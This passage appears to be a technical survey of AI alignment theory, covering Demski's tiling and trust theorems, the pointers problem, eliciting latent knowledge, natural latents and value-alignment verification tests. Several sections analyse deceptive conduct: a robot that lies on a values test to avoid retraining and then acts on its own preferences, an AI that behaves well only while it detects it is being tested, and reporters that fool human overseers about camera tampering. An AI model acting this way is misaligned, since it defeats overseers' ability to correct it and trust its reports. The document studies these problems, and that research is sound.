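He made the change because a UDT 1.0 agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from *Understanding Trust*, an agent chooses a red or green button, has its memory erased, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second try. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other choice has only a 0.2 chance of being green, whatever it does now, then green has an expected value of $2 and red $4, so it chooses red. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies, so it chooses green both times.

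Theorem 1 shows that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming policy fairness. Fairness means that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it leads to. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so fairness makes the two equally good. Without some assumption like fairness, no agent could be sure to tile, because agents might get less utility for not modifying themselves.

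Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later choice it can't predict.

**Theorem 2** reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0, but needs a further assumption called policy coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must also judge each of that policy's actions, taken singly, to be at least as good as its own. This rules out traps like the two buttons. But Demski and colleagues recognise that it also comes close to assuming the conclusion, and call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

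**Theorem 3** replaces policy coordination with assumptions that make the agent reason about its own rule. Suppose the water AI decides each morning how to run the pumps and each evening how to set a valve. In the morning, it could also install a lock that forces a particular valve setting that evening. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: the lock changes only one later choice and can't force the AI to install further locks.
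- Fine-Grained Fairness: installing the lock is worth exactly as much as pretending to install it, on the supposition that the AI will choose the locked setting anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the AI expects at least as much from "whichever evening setting belongs to the best morning-and-evening pair" as from the best pair it could name. (Argmax means the option with the highest score.)
- Action Coordination: the AI is certain that the evening setting with the highest expected utility on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
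- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the AI is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will choose.

The proof compares the lock with a series of alternatives, each at least as good as the one before:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the lock is worth the same as pretending to install it when the AI will choose the locked setting anyway.
2. Pretending is one of the morning actions that don't modify the AI. The best of those actions is at least as good, given the same evening setting.
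3. If the AI may also pick the evening setting, the best pair is at least as good again.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the AI can replace the named evening setting with "whichever setting belongs to the best pair" without expecting to lose anything.
5. By Action Coordination, it can replace that description with "whichever setting has the highest expected utility on its own".
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the AI already knows that it will choose this way, so supposing it adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary morning action.

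So the lock is never strictly better than leaving the evening choice alone. The AI reaches this conclusion without working out which setting it will choose, as Vinge's principle requires. But the theorem allows ties, and an AI that is indifferent to removing a safeguard might still remove it.

Step 1 requires less than Fine-Grained Fairness provides. The lock only has to be no better than the pretence, so penalties for real locks wouldn't affect the proof. Rewards would, for example if the regional government paid a bonus for a real lock and could recognise a fake.

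### Knowing how good a choice will be before making it

Faith in Joint Argmax is the hardest assumption to accept. Suppose there are 1,000 valve settings and the best pair the AI could name, which includes setting 412, scores 8. The AI suspects errors in its scores and thinks any setting that ranks first out of 1,000 probably did so by luck. It might then expect only 5 from "whichever setting belongs to the best pair", while still giving 8 to the pair that includes setting 412. It would therefore calculate a gain from locking in setting 412, even though its rule will choose 412 anyway.

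A logically omniscient AI can't make this mistake. It knows its own scores, so it knows that both descriptions refer to setting 412, and it values them equally. The assumption is therefore trivially true for an AI with unlimited computing power, but doubtful for an AI with limited computing power, which is the kind Vinge's principle is about. Demski and colleagues concede most of this. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the principle.

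The assumption is also one-sided, so overconfidence makes it easier to meet. An AI that expects 9 from its own choice, when the best pair it can name is worth 8, satisfies the assumption even if the 9 has no basis. The theorem thus shows that the AI won't want to change itself, but not that changing itself would be a mistake.

An online manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption by letting the AI underestimate its own choice by ε. The proof uses the assumption only once, at step 4, so the final comparison is off by at most ε. The manuscript then argues that this error will vanish on average over time if the agent keeps comparing its estimates with the rewards it receives. That part of the argument is more complicated and shows no sign of outside review.

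Even if the argument is right, a low average error rate is not enough when some errors are disastrous. An AI that goes badly wrong only in rounds with square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) does so 1,000 times in a million rounds. Its error rate is then 0.1 per cent and keeps falling towards zero, but the disasters continue. The manuscript also relies on structural conditions, including that the agent's choices in different situations are independent. It proposes forcing the agent to explore as one way to avoid needing that condition, but for a water supply this could mean trying settings that burst the mains.

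### When the trustor is a human

In all three theorems, the agent judges its later choices by the same p and u that it will use to make them. A human deciding whether to trust an AI has no guarantee that the AI will choose by the human's p and u. Suppose we try to rerun the proof from the point of view of a human considering a lock that forces the AI's response to one sensor record.

The early steps mostly carry over, with one difference at step 1. When the AI chooses to build, the human can infer that it probably found something in the record, but they can infer nothing from a forced choice. If the human thinks the AI is competent, this difference can only make the lock look worse than the free choice, which is the direction the proof needs.

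Step 4 is harder because the human has to expect the AI's choice to be at least as good, by P_H and U_H, as the best action they could name themselves, while the AI may choose by its own probabilities, P_A. The AI with the prior of 0.95 follows its rule perfectly, but it always builds, and the human would rather lock it to inaction.

A policy-aligned AI would avoid this problem because its choices maximise the same quantity the human uses to judge them. A value-learning AI needs a further condition to avoid it, such as the human's total trust in P_A. This difference is one of the better theoretical reasons for Demski's standard.

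Step 6 requires certainty that the AI follows its rule. If an AI that breaks its rule could cause a loss of 1,000, even a 1 per cent doubt is over three times what the human could accept, however good the proof about the rule. Soares and Fallenstein say people need to understand both which problem a system is meant to solve and why the actual system should be expected to solve it. A tiling theorem contributes to the first. The second may be the larger task for a trained AI whose decision rule nobody wrote down.

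The theorems also don't require the agent's values to be good. An AI that wanted to flood the region could satisfy every assumption of Theorem 3, and the theorem would show that it would not want to change that goal. Even an AI that never changes its goals can get worse by the human's standards. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, which studies AIs that must pass a verification step before they modify themselves, includes a case where the AI's true score falls because it improves a proxy instead of the real objective.

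A human who distrusts an AI will often want to retrain it, which could change its response to every sensor record at once. Limited Self-Modification excludes such changes. Demski and colleagues expect to relax it considerably, but think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because a permanent change affects infinitely many later choices and the agent can never observe all the results.

### Demski's work since *Understanding Trust*

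The theorems unrealistically assume that modifications are a separate class of actions and always work. Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes this assumption by having the agent assign every action some chance of disrupting its calculations. He called this an incremental improvement in *Understanding Trust Project Update* in January 2026. The paper doesn't prove the missing theorem about humans and AIs.

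He had already warned in *Seeking Collaborators* that researchers might completely solve the problem of limited computing power without learning much about when humans should trust AIs. He expected such work to apply mainly to AIs that trust other AIs and have fully specified values. To get closer to the human case, he proposed combining learning someone's unknown values with a version of UDT that can align with an unknown prior. Such an AI could serve people who are unsure of their own values, and he suspected it would also solve the problem of corrigibility.

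According to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme, Abram Demski has more recently given less priority to perfecting decision theory. He now models two learners that do update on evidence, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, and asks when one should trust the other. Both are logical inductors, so neither has to be logically omniscient. Unlike the 2025 theorems, this set-up at least contains two sets of beliefs.

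In *Coherent Care* (February 2026), Demski was still looking for an achievable next theorem. He acknowledged that UDT can't recommend anything until someone supplies a prior. He considered this a minor drawback for an agent that already has a prior, but a serious one for trust between humans and AIs, because he wants a theory that also covers cases where the set of propositions itself changes.

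## When the AI uses concepts the human does not have

The theorems about trust and delegation allow the human and the AI to disagree about how likely things are, but assume that both assign probabilities to the same propositions. An AI that learned its picture of the world from data may assign them to different ones. Suppose the water-system AI explains its sensor readings by two quantities in the groundwater, x and y, that no engineer has named. P_H assigns probabilities to the raw readings but not to "x is high", just as it assigns none to claims about the soil pattern that engineers have no word for.

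Policy alignment needs the human's probabilities P_H and utilities U_H for every way the world could be. If the AI describes those possibilities using concepts x and y, which the human lacks, the human has neither. A value-learning agent can use its own probabilities, but it has no utilities of its own to replace U_H, so value learning fails here too.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, showed that this difficulty arises even for an ideally rational human, one who has a causal model of the world and always maximises expected utility. It arises because the human's utility depends on latent variables, which people infer and do not observe. Happiness is one, since we see only the smile. Even trees are latent variables in this sense, because all that reaches the eye is light. The argument goes roughly as follows:

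1. People's values depend mostly on latent variables in their own model of the world, and not on what they see and hear.
2. People care about the true values of those variables, not about their own estimates.
3. Because the variables belong to a person's model, some of them may match nothing in the AI's model, or nothing in the world.
4. If the AI plans with the human's model, U_H is defined, but the AI will predict as badly as the human does.
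5. If the AI plans with its own, better model, U_H may be undefined, because its inputs are missing.

In support of the first premise, Wentworth points out that he values the happiness of people he will never meet. Someone can have utilities about strangers they never think of. Suppose U_H is a sum, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + …, with one term for each person, and an action affects only X₃. To choose well, the human only has to compare values of f(X₃) and can ignore the rest of the sum. An AI therefore can't learn the terms that the human's choices never affect by watching what the human does.

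The second premise matters when an AI tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world equal to a peaceful one. In a few other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person wants atrocities kept out of the news. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures helps only if they can tell what each action would lead to, and an action may not fit into their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern thinker's.

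For the third premise, Wentworth imagines someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing that they are. What should an AI do for this person if there are no ghosts?

The dilemma doesn't affect every concept. Wentworth thinks even an alien with a radically different model of the world could recognise the pattern we call a tree, because examining one tree tells you something about others. So the problem is to work out which of the human's latent variables correspond to something outside their head, and to what. He calls it the pointers problem because our latent variables feel to us like pointers to real things.

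### Ontological crises

A reviewer of Wentworth's post thought the question important but not very new. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) had described nearly the same problem for a single agent that replaces its own model. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects that its model contains. If the agent adopts a new ontology but its utility function refers to the old one, it has to translate the function before it can plan. For example, an agent whose goal concerns the movement of atoms might switch to a quantum model with no atoms in it.

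De Blanc finds a function φ that maps each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, with a probability for each. The utility of a new state is the expected utility of the old states it maps to. To choose φ, he also introduces a function in the other direction and looks for the pair that best lets each model simulate the other. With a good pair, translating a state into the other model, predicting there what an action will do to it, and translating back gives nearly the right answer. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

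He tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. In the best result from ten runs of a simple search, φ matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent's goal was still the right-hand end. The new middle location had no counterpart, and φ split it almost evenly between the two middle locations of the old corridor.

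That split made no difference to this agent, but it would to an agent that wanted to stand in the second location from the left. The translated function would give the new middle location a utility of about 0.5, although nothing in the original goal implies that standing there is half as good. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

### A translation by hand

Translating a very small model shows what may go wrong. Suppose the human's model of the water supply has two states, good water and bad water, with utilities of +10 and −10. Good water passes the standard test 95 per cent of the time, and bad water 5 per cent. The AI's model has four states, because x and y can each be low or high. In all the records so far, x and y have been low together or high together, since both come from the same rock. The water passed 95 per cent of tests when both were low and 5 per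 cent when both were high.

Here are two ways to translate the AI's states into the human's:

| x | y | In the records? | Translation by x | Translation by y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | yes | good | good |
| low | high | never | good | bad |
| high | low | never | bad | good |
| high | high | yes | bad | bad |

Both translations fit every past observation equally well, because they differ only about states that have never occurred.

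Now the AI considers installing a filter that removes y from the water but leaves x. It gives a probability of 0.6 to both quantities being low and 0.4 to both being high, and installing the filter reduces utility by 1. Without the filter, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2 under either translation. With the filter, water that had both quantities high will have x high and y low. If we translate by x, that water is still bad, so the expected utility with the filter is 2 − 1 = +1 and the AI should not install it. If we translate by y, all the water is good, so the expected utility with the filter is 10 − 1 = +9 and the AI should install it.

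More records of the same kind would not settle which translation to use. It is also unsafe for the AI to average over the two. If it assigns probability p to translation by y, it values the filter at 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p, which is more than 2 whenever p is above 1/8. So it would install the filter even if it considered translation by x six times as likely as translation by y.

De Blanc's criterion might even favour the wrong translation. Suppose x is what makes people ill, but the standard test reacts only to y. Filtered water will then pass 95 per cent of the time, just like good water. Since φ should preserve predictions about sensor readings, it will tend to match filtered water with good water, unless the sensors eventually record some effect of the illness.

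The reviewer of Wentworth's post proposed instead keeping the human's coarse model fixed and requiring every more detailed hypothesis to include its own mapping back to that model. U_H is then defined under every hypothesis. In the water example, translation by x and translation by y would belong to different hypotheses, and the agent's prior would assign each a probability. The reviewer agreed with Demski that this should be the human's prior, but did not settle what such an agent can learn when observations can't distinguish the hypotheses.

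### What the human should want from a translation

Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) separates this mismatch between ontologies from several related problems, such as people's inability to evaluate their own values fully and the AI's incentive to replace those values with ones that are easier to satisfy. His main example is depression, which we talk about as if it were one hidden condition, though many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce each other. Suppose people could understand only the hidden condition, and an AI's model contained only the links between the phenomena. If people asked the AI to get rid of depression, it shouldn't just convince them that depression was gone, and it shouldn't go back to their cruder model either.

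Wentworth would have the AI look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski doubts this is quite right, because there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully rather than use the best one available. He also sees no strong reason for people to want a translation. They should want the AI's estimates to track the truth about the things they care about, and they can have beliefs about whether they do without sharing the AI's concepts. For example, a patient might trust a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression, and accept the psychiatrist's judgment over their own about how depressed someone is. So Demski suggests that AIs should maximise people's values using models that people believe track those things well.

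The AI's estimates have to correlate with the truth, as the human understands it, rather than with the human's estimates. An AI that aimed to match the human's estimates could succeed by fooling the human.

Demski's suggestion fits well with the theory of deference, because total trust requires only that the human and the AI both have expectations about the same quantity. Whether the water will be good is such a quantity, even if the AI works it out from x and y. But the human then has to judge whether the AI's "good" tracks what makes people ill or only what the test detects, and they can't determine this from the records. Demski adds that people may not need to settle this. They could also approve of the AI because they expect its policy to have good results, which was the idea behind policy alignment.

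He also repaired the ghost example, in which there might seem to be nothing to do for ghosts that don't exist. In his version, the person's reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives all depend on keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. After learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep those values anyway, drop them and live for pleasure and beauty, or keep some and drop others. P_H presumably already includes a prediction of how they would react, but the person might not trust it and might want to think carefully first.

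Commenters on Demski's post were less worried. One thought it possible to contrive a mind whose values mostly depend on something that doesn't exist, but expected most of our motives to survive learning that something we believed in isn't real. Another pointed out that someone who lights incense for ghosts may also like incense or want to fit in, so the AI could still have something to serve. This seems right for ghosts, but it doesn't help with the water filter, where the human's concept works until the AI does something new.

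### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) framed the problem as one about training in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes a given sequence of actions. Another part searches for sequences whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some will look good only because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake.

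If the predictor correctly predicts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must represent the tampering internally. So ARC proposed adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they could be sure of the answer.

The trouble is that at least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

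- A **direct translator** works out the answer from the predictor's own model. If that model records what is at every position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- A **human simulator** takes the predicted video, works out what a person who watched it would believe, and gives that as the answer.

On cases that people can judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people sometimes make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistakes. When the AI finds a way to fool the camera that no person would notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Translating the water by x or by y leads to the same kind of disagreement if x is what makes people ill and y is what the test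 detects. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns that if we search for any mapping from the AI's model to ours, we may get the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to collect better training data. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then record what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of, would still miss a trick that depends on physics no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor might learn things more efficiently than any process that people can follow.

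They also tried penalising features that a human simulator would be expected to have, and found a possible way around each penalty:

| Penalty on | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human beliefs | If the predictor is large enough, translating from it is more complicated than simulating a person |
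| Computing time | The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may still be quicker than translating a huge model |
| Using what the predictor works out last | The human simulator needs the finished video | It can answer as soon as it is clear that people will be fooled |
| Working with many different predictors | The human simulator only needs the video, so it works with almost any predictor | It could recognise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |

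These failures don't show that training would produce a human simulator. ARC works on the worst case, so it rejects a method as soon as someone finds one plausible situation in which it fails. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, at first sight, that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because translating what the predictor has already computed may be the most natural way to answer. But they had no argument that this would happen.

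ARC then offered prizes for new ideas. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one group of entries that uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could rule out a pure human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter's answers might differ because of some irrelevant detail of the predictor's activity, such as the time of day.

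ARC's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish cases in which the AI predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault from cases in which it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. It proposes flagging predictions that the model reaches by an unusual internal route, which doesn't require anyone to translate the model's concepts. In the records, water passed the test because the rock contained little of either substance. With the filter, water would pass because the filter had removed y, and that difference could set off an alarm. But a filter that removed both x and y, and so made the water safe, might set off the same alarm. The human would learn that past experience no longer applies, but not whether the new water is safe.

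### Natural latents

ARC describes the core difficulty of its 2021 report as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Recent theory gives conditions under which such a mapping must at least exist. In Wentworth and Lorell (2025), *Natural Latents*, two agents called Alice and Bob have separate models with different latent variables. Let Alice be the human, with latent variable Λ_A, and Bob the AI, with latent variable Λ_B. X₁ and X₂ are two observable parts of the world, such as large batches of water samples from two towns on the same supply. The theorem has three conditions:

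- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob give the same joint probabilities to X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else.
- **Mediation:** In each model, the latent variable explains everything that connects X₁ and X₂. If Alice knows Λ_A, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂, and the same is true for Bob and Λ_B.
- **Redundancy:** Alice could work out Λ_A from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

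A latent variable is natural if it satisfies mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable part of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one part give you almost no help in predicting the details of a distant part.

If Λ_A is natural, then it is a function of Λ_B, whatever latent variable Bob uses. This is because X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ_A, so Λ_A is information they share. Λ_B contains all the information they share, so it determines Λ_A.

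Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latent variables have this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. The guarantee must hold in that case too, so X₁ must determine Λ_A. By the same argument, X₂ must also determine Λ_A, and these two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

The theorem also works when the conditions hold only approximately. Errors are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If mediation is off by ε_med and redundancy by ε_red, then once you know the mediating variable, your remaining uncertainty about the redundant one is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. In the paper's example, Carol has a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same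 again. She can nearly always predict the majority in one batch from the other, except when the coin is close to fair. Her average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, which is ε_red. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The theorem therefore implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and a more careful calculation reduces this to 0.058.

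For natural latent variables, this removes one side of the dilemma in *The Pointers Problem*. The AI can use its own model and U_H will still be defined, because the human's variable is a function of the AI's. But the theorem doesn't specify that function. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, which is hard. Also, not every concept is a natural latent. If depression is a cluster of linked phenomena, for example, there may be no single variable that all of them reveal.

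The guarantee also covers only the probabilities on which Alice and Bob agree. In the water records, x and y are always low together or high together, so translating by x and translating by y are the same function on those records. Both are correct under the theorem, but the filter creates a state that has zero probability in the records. Giving that state a small probability would hardly help. If it had a probability of 0.001 and the translation there were no better than a coin toss, the average uncertainty would rise by only 0.001 bits.

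The diamond example has a similar problem. Let X₁ be what the camera shows and X₂ be what someone standing in the vault would see. Normally, either would reveal whether the diamond is there. If someone has tampered with the camera, X₁ no longer reveals this, so redundancy fails in exactly the cases for which ARC wanted a reporter.

### Reading what a model has learned

Some evidence suggests that neural networks and people share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2023 study that found human-interpretable features in the internal activity of language models, and a 2024 study suggesting that different networks largely converge on the same internal representations. They think this convergence is usual, but they wrote their paper because observing convergence doesn't guarantee it.

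Finding concepts in a network is also easier than finding out what the network has concluded in a particular case. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to investigate what a model has learned is some variation on asking it, but a human simulator would answer such questions very convincingly. Researchers can instead train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. But a probe must learn from examples labelled by people, so it may learn to detect "people would say the diamond is there" instead of "the diamond is there", because the two match on every example that people label correctly.

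Experimenters can do better by staging cases in which they know the truth but an ordinary observer would get it wrong. A probe that simulates the observer will fail on all of these cases, so even a few correct answers are strong evidence that a probe is not doing this. Correct answers are no evidence against the probe simulating the experimenters, because such a probe would fail only when the AI fooled the experimenters too.

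## Testing an AI's values with questions

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) asked whether a short test could guarantee that any AI that passed it would decide well afterwards. A human would ask the AI a few questions about its preferences, without having to read its internal activity or follow its reasoning.

In their set-up, a reward function R gives every state of the world a score by the human's values and so does the work of U_H. The AI has its own reward function, R′, and a policy π. Let V*(s) be the highest average total reward, scored by R, that any policy could collect starting from state s, and let V^π(s) be what π collects on average. The policy is ε-value aligned in an environment if, for every state s,

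V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

When ε is 0, the AI does the best thing by the human's values wherever it starts.

Brown and colleagues define the aligned reward set as the reward functions whose every optimal policy is also optimal for the human. The definition doesn't require R′ to equal R, because an AI that doubled all the human's scores would make the same choices. Requiring only that the human's best policy also be optimal under R′ would be too lax, because an AI that scores everything at zero meets that condition. Every policy is optimal for such an AI, so it might do anything.

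### Turning values into inequalities

Suppose a robot on a small island has to reach a goal. Its reward is a weighted sum of three features: whether it gets there, how many steps it takes and how often it enters water. The human's weights are 50, −1 and −50, as in one of the paper's examples. The robot can take three routes.

| Route | Goal reached | Steps | Water entered | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
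| Dry path | 1 | 4 | 0 | 46 |
| Short cut through water | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Wandering | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Call the robot's own weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. It prefers the dry path to the short cut if w₁ + 4w₂ is more than w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃, which simplifies to

2w₂ − w₃ > 0

It prefers the dry path to wandering if w₁ + 4w₂ is more than 10w₂, or

w₁ − 6w₂ > 0

These two inequalities are the whole test.

| Robot's weights | 2w₂ − w₃ | w₁ − 6w₂ | Route it takes |
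|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −1, −5) | 3 | 16 | Dry path |
| (10, −3, −5) | −1 | 28 | Short cut through water |
| (10, −1, −100) | 98 | 16 | Dry path |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Any |

The robot with weights (10, −3, −5) dislikes walking so much that it would rather get wet, and fails the first inequality. The robot with weights (10, −1, −100) would rather wander than enter the water, the opposite of the human's ranking. It still passes because the test checks only which route the robot ranks first. The indifferent robot fails because both inequalities are strict.

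A full test has one inequality for each combination of a state, a best action in that state and a worse one. A standard calculation removes the many inequalities that follow from others. In the paper's version of the island, two comparisons between routes are enough. Brown and colleagues prove that any AI that satisfies all the inequalities belongs to the aligned reward set, but an AI in that set can still fail the test. For example, if the human considers two routes equally good, a robot that ranks one first and the other last fails even though it is harmless.

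Passing the test certifies the AI only for the environment that generated the inequalities. Suppose a landslide lengthens the dry path from four steps to eight. The human still prefers it, by 42 to −2. But the robot with weights (10, −1, −5), which passed, now scores it at 2 and the short cut at 3, so it goes through the water. To the robot, entering water is as bad as five extra steps, while to the human it is as bad as fifty. The test missed this difference because the dry path was originally only two steps longer than the short cut.

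### Which questions are enough

An examiner can verify an AI's values exactly with several kinds of question, provided the AI is rational for some reward function built from features it shares with the human. The examiner can ask for the weights on those features, which takes one question, or ask how the AI scores individual states and solve for the weights, which takes at most one question per feature. The examiner can also ask how much total reward the AI expects from various states and actions, or which of two courses of events it prefers.

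Brown and colleagues conclude that no finite number of observed actions can verify exact alignment when the examiner knows nothing else about the AI's policy, because the AI could have chosen correctly by chance. An AI that chooses at random between a right and a wrong action will pass a ten-question test about once in a thousand tries, and adding questions makes this less likely but never impossible. An examiner who could see the probability of each action in every state could verify exact alignment, at least in a small environment.

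They also have a theorem for the landslide problem. If the examiner can build test environments, two are enough to certify a rational AI for every environment with the same states and rewards, whatever the actions and their effects. Both tests let the AI choose between staying in its present state and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. The human would narrowly prefer to stay in the first environment and to gamble in the second.

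For example, in the water plan, suppose the human values a failed rebuild at 0, a successful one at 1, and leaving the old system alone at 0.5. The AI should prefer leaving the system alone to a rebuild with a 0.45 chance of success, but should prefer a rebuild if the chance is 0.55. An AI that makes both choices must value the old system somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55.

Each of the "two queries" in this theorem is a complete policy, so with a million states the examiner would have to check about two million choices. The tolerance also has to be tight, because small errors add up over time. If each state scores between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the total can reach 100. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, the examiner has to establish every state's score to within 0.005. The proof also has to exclude an AI that is indifferent to everything, since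 it could make all the right choices by chance.

### How well the tests worked

Brown and colleagues tried the tests on grids like the island, using misaligned AIs with random reward functions. Questions about weights and preferences caught all of them. Misaligned AIs sometimes passed tests that only required them to choose actions.

The researchers then ran a driving simulation without giving the examiner the human's weights. A simulated human compared pairs of drives, and a program turned the answers into a test. The best tests classified every AI correctly, and one needed only six questions, selected from 100 that the simulated human had answered. The researchers counted an AI as aligned if it agreed with the simulated human on a much longer list of comparisons, drawn from more than 1,000. The result therefore shows that six questions can replace a long examination of the same kind, but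 not that the long examination predicts good driving.

In a pilot study with the researchers themselves as participants, the highest accuracy was 72 per cent, on a set of AIs chosen so that about half were aligned. To decide whether an AI was really aligned, the researchers looked at a drive that was optimal under the AI's reward function and judged whether it seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it doesn't cover situations that a reasonable driver would rarely get into.

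Taken at face value, an accuracy of 72 per cent would be useful for some decisions. Suppose the human initially gives the water-system AI a 0.2 chance of being misaligned, and the test is wrong equally often about aligned and misaligned AIs. A pass then reduces the chance to about 0.09. This is well below the 0.375 the human could accept for the ordinary water plan, but about 30 times too high if a misaligned AI could poison the supply, and repeating the same questions wouldn't lower it further.

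### What a pass assumes

The theorems require the human and the AI to share features, but they may not if the AI uses concepts the human doesn't have. Brown and colleagues answer that the features can be arbitrarily complex, and that robots can sometimes detect when they are missing one and ask for it.

The test also checks the robot's values but assumes its beliefs are correct. A rational robot, as the paper defines it, plans with the true effects of its actions, so it can choose wrongly only if its values are wrong. In the two special environments, the examiner sets the probabilities of the gambles, which nobody can do for the real water plan. Demski's value-learning agent knows U_H perfectly and would pass every such test, but with a prior of 0.95 it would still build regardless of what the sensors recorded. To certify a policy-aligned AI, the examiner would also have to test whether it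 uses P_H, which requires asking it what to do given records the human can't read.

The test requires one fixed reward function that determines both the AI's answers and its later decisions, and a trained AI may not have one. This is a stronger requirement than being rational for some reward function, which every AI meets because any behaviour is rational if all outcomes score zero.

Rationality also makes honest answers less likely. Suppose the robot that prefers the short cut knows that its developers will retrain it if it fails the test. By its own weights, it does better to claim that it prefers the dry path, pass the test, and go through the water later. Brown and colleagues point out that a rational agent can answer any question about its values, but this ability doesn't give it a reason to answer truthfully.

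An AI that can tell when it is being tested doesn't need to lie about its preferences, since it can act well until the test is over. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that models can detect signs of a test and change their behaviour in response, and treats this assumption as relevant in practice. The paper argues that no finite set of behavioural tests can then identify an AI's values, because an AI that does whatever passes the tests would give the same answers as one that serves the human. This result is theoretical and doesn't establish how often real models behave this way.

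Finally, someone has to know the right answers. When the questions are about actions, the examiner must work out the best action in each state, which the human can't do for 3,000 valves. Questions about outcomes are much easier, because a human who doesn't know which valve settings would prevent a burst main may still know whether they would prefer one burst main or a month of low pressure. This seems the most useful feature of the tests for someone who can't follow an AI's reasoning. It works as long as the examiner can describe the outcomes fully enough not to mislead the human.

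### From past behaviour to new conditions

An AI's choices in a new setting may be impossible to predict, even when observers have a long record of its decisions instead of answers to six questions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, under conditions that favour the observers. They assume that the AI maximises expected utility, that observers can see the utility it is pursuing, and that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have watched it.

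In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. These are the success rates it has learned:

| Patients | Share of all patients | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With good blood pressure | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| With poor blood pressure | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| All | 100% | 40% | 60% |

The AI therefore gives B. Now suppose doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The record doesn't include anyone whose blood pressure is good only because of a drug, and such patients may respond differently from those whose blood pressure was already good. The paper constructs two models of the world that both fit the whole record. In one, A would succeed for 20 per cent of the new patients and B for 80 per cent. In the other, A would succeed for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. Observers can't tell which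 model the AI has learned, so they can't tell which treatment it will choose.

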